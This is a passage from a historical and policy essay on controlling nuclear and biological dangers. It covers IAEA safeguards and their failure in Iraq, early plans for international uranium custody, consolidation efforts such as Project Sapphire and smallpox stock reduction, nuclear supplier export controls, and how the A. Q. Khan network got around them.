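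The critics are right about the arithmetic, and the IAEA mostly doesn't meet its monthly goal for plutonium at the largest plants. This shortfall matters less because there are few such plants, and most facilities under safeguards handle countable items or small amounts. A government planning to cheat also has to consider that inspectors already visit its declared plants, and the best-known violators have generally chosen to build elsewhere.

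### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq did so, partly on the same site. It had joined the NPT in 1969, and by 1990 IAEA inspectors were visiting the Tuwaitha research centre outside Baghdad about twice a year. They checked the fuel for its research reactors and found no discrepancies in the accounts.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to search anywhere in the country. That June, a team near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying away large equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The equipment belonged to a programme for enriching uranium with giant electromagnets. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. Iraq had been installing the machines at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and was building a second plant at Ash Sharqat. It was also working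 on centrifuges, and had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha. In September, inspectors seized documents on the design of a bomb. They refused to give the papers back, and Iraqi troops held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. They had audited the declared material correctly, but their job did not include looking for anything else.

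The IAEA's legal mandate was wider than its practice. A comprehensive agreement gives the agency the "right and obligation to ensure" that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities in the state, not only what the state declares. The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" of a suspicious place, but it had never used this power to search an undeclared site, and it had little information of its own to justify a request. National intelligence agencies had also done poorly. The US Air Force's survey of the war found that planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began, whereas inspectors later identified more than twenty sites.

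The failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme was one of the most serious in the history of arms control, but it gives little support to the claim that enforcement requires mass surveillance. Saddam Hussein's government watched its own population about as closely as any in the world, and its security services helped to hide the programme. Foreign inspectors lacked access to buildings beyond the ones they were inspecting, and lacked information about them. The programme had large plants, a heavy demand for electricity and a long list of foreign purchases, and someone could have monitored all of these without watching ordinary Iraqis.

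### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the remedy, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. A state signs it in addition to its safeguards agreement, and it expands what the state must declare and where inspectors may go.

A state with a protocol in force must describe its uranium mines, every building on its nuclear sites, and its research on the fuel cycle, even when that research uses no nuclear material. It must also declare factories that make certain specialised equipment, such as centrifuge parts, and any exports of that equipment. Under the old rules, a workshop making centrifuge parts could remain unknown to the IAEA until someone put uranium into the centrifuges. The new declarations give the IAEA more information to check for consistency and to compare with trade records and satellite images.

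Inspectors also gain "complementary access", usually on 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already on a nuclear site can ask to see another building there on as little as two hours' notice. The host may hide commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer the question that prompted the visit. The protocol does not allow them to tour these places mechanically or systematically, and the IAEA uses the power sparingly. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counted 183 such visits among 3,011 inspections and other field checks, or about 6%.

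Environmental sampling makes a short visit far more useful. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium and measures their isotopes. Enrichment leaves traces that are hard to clean away. If a plant has declared nothing above 5% enrichment and a sample contains particles at 60%, its government has to explain the difference. The cause can be innocent, such as contaminated second-hand equipment. The IAEA's laboratory near Vienna shares the analysis with laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission.

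The wider information has changed how the IAEA plans. For a growing number of states, it now identifies each technically plausible path to a bomb and estimates how long the state would need to complete it. It gives more attention to paths that would take two years or less than to those that would take five years or more. It also gives more attention to paths that involve separated plutonium, HEU, enrichment or reprocessing. For paths that involve a secret plant, outside experts helped define a model plant with standard times for processing a significant quantity. By mid-2025, the IAEA had prepared plans under its latest method for 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

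Some of this is closer to bulk collection than anything the IAEA did before 1991. Its software gathers open-source material automatically, and analysts then decide what is relevant. But the analysts are looking for signs of nuclear activity by states, and the protocol gives them no power over private communications.

The protocol is voluntary, which limits its reach. In mid-2025, 144 states had one in force, while 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Some of these 47 see the protocol as an extra burden on countries that have already given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. Brazil and Argentina also inspect each other through a joint agency. A state can also stop applying its protocol, as Iran did in February 2021 (IAEA, 2024). The EU (2026) considers a comprehensive agreement plus the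 protocol the current standard of verification under the NPT, but it can only urge the remaining states to accept the protocol.

### The conclusions and the cost

Whether a state has a protocol largely determines what the IAEA can conclude about it. The fullest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The agency can reach it only if it has found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. Otherwise it vouches only for what the state declared, which is roughly what it could have said about Iraq in 1990.

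In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and made more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2025, it made nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 places, according to agency findings reported by the Egyptian outlet Elbalad News (2026).

| Finding | States in 2024 | States in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 | 75 |
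| Declared material did; evaluation of possible undeclared activities still open | 61 | 63 |
| Declared material did; no Additional Protocol in force | 31 | 32 |
| Limited finding for selected or specified items (the five nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan) | 8 | 8 |
| No conclusion, because of an outdated agreement | 15 | 11 |

The 2025 column leaves out Iran, where the IAEA could not draw a conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities. The states in the last row have little or no declared nuclear material and still use an old form of "small quantities protocol", which suspends most reporting and inspection. The IAEA decided in 2005 that this form was a weakness. Three other NPT members had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2025. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, so one member remains without an agreement.

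Fewer than half of the 190 states therefore get the full conclusion. For most countries, the agency has not ruled out the kind of failure it had in Iraq, though many of them have no reactor or enrichment plant, and an open evaluation does not mean the agency is accusing a state of wrongdoing.

The IAEA's safeguards operation is small. In 2023, it had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions. An undated IAEA brochure puts the core group of inspectors at just over 275. They and their colleagues spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, about ten for each of the 1,367 places under safeguards. Those places held 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material, most of it in spent fuel, so the cost was roughly €800 per significant quantity. These figures exclude the costs to national accounting offices and plant operators.

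The IAEA has less money relative to its workload than it used to. According to the agency, staff numbers have fallen from 873 in 2021, when its regular budget was €147 million. It increasingly monitors sites remotely. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, up from 1,768 in 2023, while the number of seals it verified fell from 26,000 to a little over 24,000. Satellite images can show a new building but not what is in a can of plutonium, so inspectors still have to measure the material at every site that holds it.

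## Keeping dangerous materials with few custodians

Consolidation means reducing the number of places and holders that keep dangerous material. Inspectors then have less to measure, seal and film, and thieves have fewer targets.

Moving material to fewer custodians reduces the risk of theft more if the worst-guarded stores are emptied first. In an invented example, 50 stores hold bomb material. Ten are badly guarded, each with a 3% chance of a theft in any year, and the other forty have a 0.5% chance each. The chance of at least one theft in a year is about 40%. Emptying the ten badly guarded stores cuts it to 18%, while emptying ten of the others cuts it only to 37%. This assumes that whoever receives the material can guard it without extra risk.

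### One owner for the world's uranium

The earliest and most ambitious official plan for consolidation, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), proposed a single owner for all the world's uranium. This is *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that Joy cited, named after Dean Acheson, the State Department official who supervised it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board of five consultants.

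The board unanimously rejected the common idea it had started from, that nations could outlaw the bomb and rely on inspection alone as the safeguard. Peaceful and military work use much of the same equipment, so an inspector would have to judge what an operator intended. The board cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the wartime type would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of any rank as well as read the instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The board expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would, and doubted that good scientists would take a job policing and auditing.

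This is close to the factual premise of the totalitarianism objection, and it predates Joy's essay by more than fifty years. But the board concluded that the solution was to reduce the number of things that needed inspecting.

Under its plan, a UN agency called the Atomic Development Authority would control all uranium and thorium. It would run every mine, refinery, enrichment plant and plutonium-producing reactor, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers and small research reactors. With a licence, they could also run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the board thought unsuitable for bombs.

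The main advantage, as Barnard and colleagues put it, was that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Anyone other than the Authority who mined uranium or built an enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out the purpose. The board therefore planned no large-scale inspection except of raw materials. If the Authority suspected a hidden plant, it could take its evidence to an international court, which might ask the host country to let inspectors in. The board also wanted to spread the Authority's own plants among several nations, so that no country could gain too much by seizing the ones on its soil.

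The board was too hopeful about denatured fuel. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that denaturing does not work as people then believed. This is true of plutonium, but diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium makes it useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again.

The board was too pessimistic about inspection, at least about how many inspectors it would take. The IAEA now covers the world with fewer inspectors than the board wanted for one plant. But Iraq showed how much those inspectors could miss. The Spectator (1946) had warned that inspectors "would not always know what to look for", which fairly describes what happened with Iraq's electromagnets.

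### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan at the United Nations. Baruch revised it to return mining and refining to private industry, to make punishment for violators swift and certain, and to suspend the Security Council veto in atomic matters so that no great power could protect itself from punishment. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, the earlier report had deliberately avoided both enforcement and the veto.

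Baruch's plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium. The United States would learn a valuable secret before giving up anything comparable, and could then withdraw. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their atomic progress and of their uranium. Under the plan, they would have had to give up both at the start.

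The negotiators spent much of their time on the veto, although it probably mattered little. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could take any action they thought necessary, including war, whether or not that country had a veto.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

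A more tactful proposal would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's files which show that he cared how the Soviet position looked. In October 1946, the scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin agreed to propose special inspection bodies. But he had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

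Many American officials saw no urgent need for a deal either, because they expected their monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked good enough uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". They think any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence.

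So nobody found out whether the Authority could have policed the world's uranium without watching scientists and students. The plan's failure is evidence of how hard it is for rivals to agree on a single custodian, particularly when one of them already has the weapon. Governments later took a more modest approach, reducing the number of holders a few at a time.

### Buying the uranium and taking it away

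The simplest method is to remove the material. In autumn 1993, American officials learned that roughly 600 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU) was in a poorly protected building in Kazakhstan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995). The uranium had been at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk since before the Soviet Union collapsed. The National Security Archive puts its enrichment at over 90%.

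Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, wanted the uranium removed, and Russia knew about the plan. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that 31 American specialists arrived in early October 1994 and spent nearly a month secretly packing 581 kg of uranium into 448 barrels. The uranium went to the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on 21 November, according to NTI's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. The United States paid for it.

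Frontline's *Project Sapphire* says the material was enough for 25 Hiroshima-type bombs. That seems too high, because the Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kg of uranium, so the true figure is nearer ten. The material amounted to about 21 significant quantities by the IAEA's measure. Either way, 31 people removed more bomb material than most nuclear programmes ever make, with the owner's consent and without having to watch anyone in Kazakhstan.

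### Diluting 500 tonnes of Russian uranium

Removal was impractical for Russia, which had far more HEU and did not want to hand it over. In 1993 it agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled warheads and sell the product to the United States as reactor fuel. The 500 tonnes was enough for 20,000 warheads at 25 kg each.

The dilution is called down-blending. Mixing 1 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment with 30 kg at 1.5% gives 31 kg at about 4.4%, which suits an ordinary power reactor. Turning it back into bomb material would take an enrichment plant. American monitors visited the Russian plants that did the blending, and instruments on the pipes measured the flow and enrichment. Russian monitors visited American plants to check that the uranium went into fuel.

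The last shipment arrived in December 2013. For much of the programme's life, this uranium supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations, and so generated roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. Russia earned billions of dollars from it at a time when its nuclear workers were badly paid and its stores were poorly guarded.

The deal made theft less likely and gave Russia a reason to dismantle warheads, but it did little to limit the Russian government itself, which kept hundreds of tonnes of HEU and could have made more in its own enrichment plants. Russia chose not to extend the deal and moved to ordinary commercial fuel sales.

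### Research reactors that no longer need bomb-grade fuel

The United States and the Soviet Union had also exported highly enriched uranium to research reactors around the world, many of them at universities. In 1978 the United States began developing replacement fuel with less than 20% uranium-235. Fuel at just under 20% needs nearly five times as much uranium as fuel at 93% to hold the same amount of uranium-235. Because a reactor core has a fixed size, engineers had to develop denser fuels. More than 100 reactors and isotope plants have since converted or shut down.

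Nigeria's research reactor at Ahmadu Bello University in Zaria switched to low-enriched uranium in 2018, and its old fuel, about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium (HEU), went back to China, which had supplied it. Officials had worried that Boko Haram, an Islamist group fighting in the country's north, might get hold of it. The fuel was far too little for a bomb on its own, so the main benefit was that Nigeria no longer had to guard any HEU. Some of the most powerful research reactors, including several in the United States, were still waiting for suitable low-enriched fuel in the mid-2020s, which weakened the American case for asking others to convert.

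### A fuel bank for countries without enrichment plants

A country with power reactors may want its own enrichment plant in case foreign suppliers cut it off, but the same plant can make HEU. The IAEA therefore set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium that a member can buy from if politics interrupts its normal supply. NTI gave 50 million dollars and governments paid the rest. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in 2010, and it opened in August 2017 at the Ulba plant, where the Sapphire uranium had been. The IAEA owns the reserve and Kazakhstan guards it.

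Two shipments in 2019 brought the stock to 90 tonnes, about enough to fill one large power reactor. By the mid-2020s no country had drawn on it. The bank may still reassure governments that never use it, as insurance does, but it is hard to name one that gave up enrichment because of it. The United Arab Emirates had already promised in 2009 not to enrich uranium, as part of a nuclear trade agreement with the United States.

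Iran is the harder case because it went on enriching even though Russia agreed to fuel its Bushehr power reactor and take back the spent fuel. Iranian officials often said that Iran had bought a stake in a European enrichment company in the 1970s and received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. This story obviously served their interests, but many countries with no bomb programme also disliked schemes in which only a few suppliers would enrich and everyone else would have to trust them. The IAEA bank lets its customers keep the right to enrich, which made it acceptable but limited what it could achieve.

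### Fewer countries, more plutonium

The number of countries with weapons-usable material (HEU or separated plutonium) has fallen by more than half since the early 1990s. NTI counted 25 after a round of removals that began in 2012 and said this was half the 1992 number, which implies about 50 in 1992. NTI (2021) counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram in 2012 and 22 in its 2020 index. NTI's *For Professors* names seven that gave up all or most of their stocks after the 2012 count: Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam.

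Progress has since slowed. NTI's page on its security index still puts the number of countries holding the material at 22. Most of the countries that gave up their material had small amounts that they did not need for weapons. The remaining holders include every nuclear-armed state and some countries with large civil nuclear programmes.

The count also doesn't show how much material there is. NTI (2023) found total stockpiles growing and security getting worse for the first time since its index began. Civilian HEU was declining, but civilian plutonium was increasing. Critics in the 1970s had feared that wide use of plutonium fuel would threaten civil liberties. Keeping plutonium in a few countries means fewer people have to work under tight security, but it doesn't reduce the amount of plutonium.

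Custodians can be careless as well. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, the plant that had received the Kazakh uranium, and painted slogans on the building where it stores HEU. They had no way to get inside, but guards should have stopped them much sooner.

### Smallpox in two laboratories

Smallpox is the best-known biological example of consolidation. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, which left laboratories as the only likely source of another outbreak. The following year Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, died of smallpox after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in the same building.

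About 75 laboratories reported holding the smallpox virus in the mid-1970s. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked laboratories to destroy their stocks or send them to an approved centre. By 1984 only two acknowledged having the virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to the Vector laboratory in Siberia in 1994.

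A WHO committee reviews proposals for research on live smallpox virus, and WHO teams inspect the safety of the two laboratories that hold it about every two years. Other laboratories may request pieces of the virus's DNA for approved work, but may not hold more than a fifth of its genome or pass the pieces on. The system monitors only the few people who work with the virus. In the United States, the Select Agent Program adds registration and background checks for people who handle dangerous pathogens.

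Rules for virus stocks have to concentrate on who can get into the freezer, because a virus multiplies and can't be tracked by quantity as nuclear material is. Removing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a store 8 kg lighter, but a thief can grow more virus from a trace, and the original vial may look untouched. There is therefore no useful "significant quantity" for a virus, as there is for plutonium.

The rules also depend on laboratories knowing what they have. In July 2014, staff clearing a cold room on the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s among boxes of old samples. The official count of two laboratories holding the virus had therefore been wrong for three decades. The CDC grew live virus from two of the vials and destroyed all six in February 2015 with WHO observers watching.

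Mass surveillance would not have helped here, because nobody was hiding the vials or planning to use them, and the people who had stored them were long gone. A search of old freezers would have found them, but there are many such freezers, and the WHO had relied on governments to say that theirs held none.

The two custodians have also caused concern. Defectors from the Soviet weapons programme said the Soviet Union developed smallpox as a weapon while holding one of the official stocks. In 2019 a gas explosion during repairs started a fire at Vector, though Russian officials said it did not affect any area holding dangerous pathogens.

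Other governments have repeatedly asked why Russia and the United States should keep a virus that everyone else gave up. In the 1990s, the WHO's member states agreed to destroy the last stocks by 1999, but they postponed this so that scientists could finish work on vaccines and drugs, and the two countries still have them. Many developing countries have pressed for a firm date. The two holders and their supporters say that the research is unfinished and that someone else may have kept the virus secretly, a possibility that the vials in Bethesda made harder to dismiss.

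Custody of rinderpest, a cattle disease that once caused famines, is less exclusive. After the disease was declared eradicated in 2011, laboratories in 35 countries still held samples or vaccine strains. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health asked the laboratories to destroy this material or move it to a small group of approved laboratories, which includes an African Union vaccine centre in Ethiopia. Spreading custody across continents gives fewer countries a reason to complain, but leaves more sites to guard.

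Britain's Pirbright Institute destroyed most of its large rinderpest collection in 2019, after recording the samples' genetic sequences. Keeping the sequences is safe only as long as nobody can easily turn them back into a virus.

### Horsepox and the end of scarcity

In 2017 it became public that David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta had made horsepox virus using DNA they ordered from a company. Horsepox is a close relative of smallpox and was believed to be extinct in nature. Evans put the cost at about 100,000 dollars. Tonix, an American drug company, backed the work because it wanted to develop horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, and Evans had already described the work to the WHO's smallpox committee in 2016.

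The biosecurity specialist Gregory Koblentz argued that the experiment's medical benefit was small because safer smallpox vaccines already existed, while the published work would help others recreate smallpox itself. Evans replied that experts had long expected that such a virus could be made, since another team had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and that governments needed to face this. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after the journal's committee on research with possible harmful uses judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

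Evans was probably right that somebody would have done it before long, but that is a weak reason to publish the details, because a practical demonstration can save an imitator many failed attempts. The critics were right to ask what the public got in return.

The experiment also complicated the dispute over whether to destroy the last smallpox stocks. Supporters of destruction could argue that researchers no longer needed to keep a virus they could remake in an emergency, while opponents could answer that destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee the virus was gone. On either view, the two freezers are no longer the only possible source of smallpox, although they remain an easier one than synthesis for anyone who can get into them.

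For now, even someone who knows how to enrich uranium needs a plant and years of work, so taking 581 kg of enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan put a bomb out of reach for most people who might have wanted one. For a virus with a published genome, the scarce things are instead laboratory skill and made-to-order DNA, so some governments and companies now want DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

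## Controlling exports through agreements among suppliers

For decades, sellers of nuclear equipment have had to screen their orders. A government that cannot buy or steal bomb material must build the plants that make it, and few countries can produce every part of such a plant. The main exporting countries have therefore formed supplier regimes, which are informal groups with no treaty or inspectors. Their members agree on a common list of controlled items and apply it through their own national laws.

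The largest agreement among nuclear suppliers is the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which describes its work in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Its 48 member governments decide by consensus. The group has no secretariat or general budget, so Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the papers, the United States runs the system for sharing information, and Germany hosts the website. Each government decides for itself whether to license a particular export, without a group vote.

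### From CoCom to the present groups

From 1949 the Western allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Any member could veto another's sale of a listed item, but the veto didn't help if an exporter lied about its goods. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines for submarine propellers after telling the Japanese government they were a simpler model. CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994.

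Unlike CoCom, which targeted one bloc, the later groups target types of weapon. Most of these groups began after a government had misused imported goods.

| Regime | Why and when it began | Members | What it lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | 1971, to interpret the NPT's rule on nuclear exports | 39 states | Nuclear material and equipment designed for nuclear use |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975, after India's nuclear test of 1974 | 48 states | Much the same items, plus dual-use goods since 1992 |
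| Australia Group | 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran | 42 states and the EU | Chemicals, germs, toxins and the equipment to make them |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987, when the G7 states feared the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | 35 states | Missiles, drones and their parts, with the strictest rules for those that can carry 500 kg for 300 km |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996, to replace CoCom | 42 states | Conventional weapons and dual-use goods such as electronics |

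India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven nuclear suppliers, including the Soviet Union, met in London the following year. In 1978 they published a common "trigger list" of items whose sale triggers a demand for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country.

The group then did very little until Iraq exposed a gap in the list. Iraq had bought dual-use machines, which have both civilian and weapons uses, and used them to make the specialised equipment that suppliers would not sell it. In 1992 the group added a second list, which covered some 65 dual-use items according to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a guide from VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification.

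A list has no legal force until a government adopts it. South Africa adopted the dual-use list through its Department of Trade and Industry's *Declaration of Certain Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials and Related Technology Items* (2002), a notice under an existing national law. After that, a South African firm that exported a listed item without permission was breaking South African law.

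Members also tell each other when they refuse a dual-use sale. Before another member approves the same sale, it must consult the government that refused, so that a buyer turned down in Germany can't simply go to Italy.

### One milling machine, from order to end-use check

Suppose a machine-tool maker in a Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) country receives an order from a foreign firm that says it makes aircraft parts. The maker checks the machine against the control list. The NSG's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) cover most milling machines that can move along five axes at once, and simpler ones accurate to better than 6 micrometres, less than a tenth of the width of a typical human hair. This machine has five axes, so the maker needs a licence. It would not need one for a machine that could only cut gears.

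The buyer signs a statement of how and where it will use the machine. It also promises that nobody will use the machine, or a copy of it, for nuclear explosives or in nuclear plants outside IAEA safeguards.

Officials at the national licensing office then ask whether the machine suits the stated work and whether the work suits the buyer. A five-axis machine is a normal purchase for an aircraft supplier but a strange one for a furniture maker. They consider whether the buyer's country has joined the NPT, whether the buyer has bought things illegally before, and whether the country's export controls would prevent a resale. They also look for earlier refusals. If the country does not follow the NSG's guidelines, they ask for a promise that nobody will re-export the machine without their consent.

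If the answers are satisfactory, the office issues the licence, and customs officers can check it against the shipment. Some governments later send an official to confirm that the machine is where the buyer said it would be. The guidelines do not require this visit, and the buyer could move the machine after it. Some manufacturers therefore fit a sensor that locks the machine if anyone moves it.

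Under a "catch-all" rule that the NSG adopted in 2004, exporters also need a licence for any unlisted item that is or may be intended for a nuclear explosive programme. The rule can stop a bomb-maker from buying useful equipment that the list omits, but only if the exporter or the government has some reason to suspect the buyer.

### How A. Q. Khan bought centrifuges and then sold them

The network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around most of these controls. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took designs home to Pakistan, which wanted a bomb after India's nuclear test, and ran the country's enrichment plant at Kahuta. He bought the parts through middlemen, many of them European engineers he had known for years. Pakistanis revere Khan as the father of their bomb, according to *Shopping for Bombs* (2006),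 a Carnegie Council event on a book about him.

Khan later used the same contacts to sell nuclear technology. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) identifies Iran as apparently his first major customer, in 1987. By the early 1990s, Western intelligence agencies suspected that Iran was getting Pakistani help, but governments did little to stop it.

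Much of what is known about the sales comes from Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had sold air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. According to the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), Tahir said that Khan asked him in 1994 or 1995 to forward two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which arrived in two briefcases at the apartment where Khan stayed in Dubai.

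Libya was a bigger and less capable customer. Khan offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a Libyan official thought the project too demanding, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). The Libyans bought technical information around 1990 and thought they had overpaid. They returned in 1995, and in 1997 they received 20 assembled centrifuges of an early type and parts for 200 more. They tested one successfully in 2000, then ordered 5,000 of a more advanced model and later doubled the order. Khan's network also supplied about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon.

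*AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, estimates that the 10,000 centrifuges needed about a million parts. Khan's associates divided the work among companies in many countries, so that few suppliers could see what they were helping to build.

Tahir placed one large order with SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering company whose factory had about 30 permanent staff. He told the company that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father had long dealt with Khan, supervised the work. He took back each drawing when a component was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. SCOPE made 14 types of component from aluminium it bought from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company, and sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

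The Malaysian police said the aluminium was not a controlled item, but this is doubtful for some of it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* includes a June 2002 invoice for high-strength aluminium tubes suited to centrifuge rotors, the sort that nuclear control lists cover.

The finished parts were harder to recognise. The police showed photographs of them to Malaysia's nuclear experts, who could not confirm that they came from a centrifuge and said they might fit many industrial or household devices. A customs officer with a control list would probably not have recognised them either. The network made the parts in Malaysia and shipped them through the United Arab Emirates. Neither country belonged to the NSG, and both had weak export controls.

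### The BBC China and Libya's renunciation

The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 Iraq war, later reported that British intelligence knew by early 2000 that Khan was discussing sales of nuclear technology. The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, recruited sources inside the network and watched it for several years. George Tenet, who ran the CIA, wrote that acting too early would have removed only the top of the network and let it re-form.

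Waiting allowed the network to keep supplying Libya, which received the uranium hexafluoride, the weapon documents and most of its centrifuge parts after early 2000. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon designs, existed in electronic form, so nobody can be sure that investigators recovered every copy.

*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), which draws on interviews with former officials, reports that Libyan representatives approached the British in March 2003, as the Iraq war began. They wanted to "clear the air" about unconventional weapons and end their country's isolation. In September the Libyan leader, Muammar Qadhafi, was still resisting inspections.

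That autumn the agencies learned that the BBC China, a German-owned ship, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. With German and Italian consent, the ship went to the Italian port of Taranto, where the authorities removed five containers on 4 October. The cargo papers described the contents as used machine parts. The Malaysian police list adds up to more than 25,000 components, including 2,208 centrifuge casings, enough for about a fifth of the machines Libya had ordered.

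Three days later a British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence, and they agreed to let American and British experts visit. The experts left in late October convinced that Libya was still hiding things. After another confrontation and a second visit in December, Libya admitted having a nuclear weapons programme and stocks of chemical weapons. It publicly renounced both on 19 December 2003.

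The talks were already seven months old when the seizure took place, but the seizure made denial much harder for the Libyans. RUSI points out that it also gave the Americans and British evidence they could show the Libyans without revealing their informants.

The operation missed some of the goods. Tahir claimed that another supplier's equipment for Libya was on the same ship and got through, and that he sent electrical equipment via Dubai two weeks later. According to an inspectors' report described by the Mail & Guardian (2004), one container of advanced centrifuge parts also escaped the search and reached Libya in March 2004, three months after Libya gave up the programme.

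In September 2003, Tenet had already shown Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, blueprints in a New York hotel and told him that Khan was selling his country's secrets. Khan confessed on television in early 2004. Musharraf pardoned him but kept him under house arrest. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (2005) left open whether Pakistani officials had been involved.

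Few of Khan's associates spent long in prison. News of the seizure apparently alarmed one group in South Africa. The Mail & Guardian's *SA's nuclear bazaar* (2006) reports that someone there allegedly received a text message saying "the bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". American officials pressed the Swiss government to stop its case against the Tinners and destroy the evidence, saying this would protect intelligence operations and keep nuclear designs from terrorists. Two investigative writers in the Los Angeles Times (2011) attributed the pressure to less respectable motives, since the CIA had paid the family large sums and a trial could have shown how many secrets the network had already put on the market.

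### What governments changed

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state, whether or not it belongs to a supplier regime, to control exports of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution leaves the details to each government, and the committee that monitors its implementation has no power to inspect anyone. Malaysia, for example, did not pass a comprehensive law on strategic trade until 2010.

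The NSG adopted its catch-all rule the same year as the resolution, and in 2005 it told members to consider whether a buyer's country has effective export controls. The United States also cited the seizure of the BBC China to promote its Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to stop suspicious shipments. The initiative had 16 participants at the time, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya*, and more than 100 states have since endorsed it.

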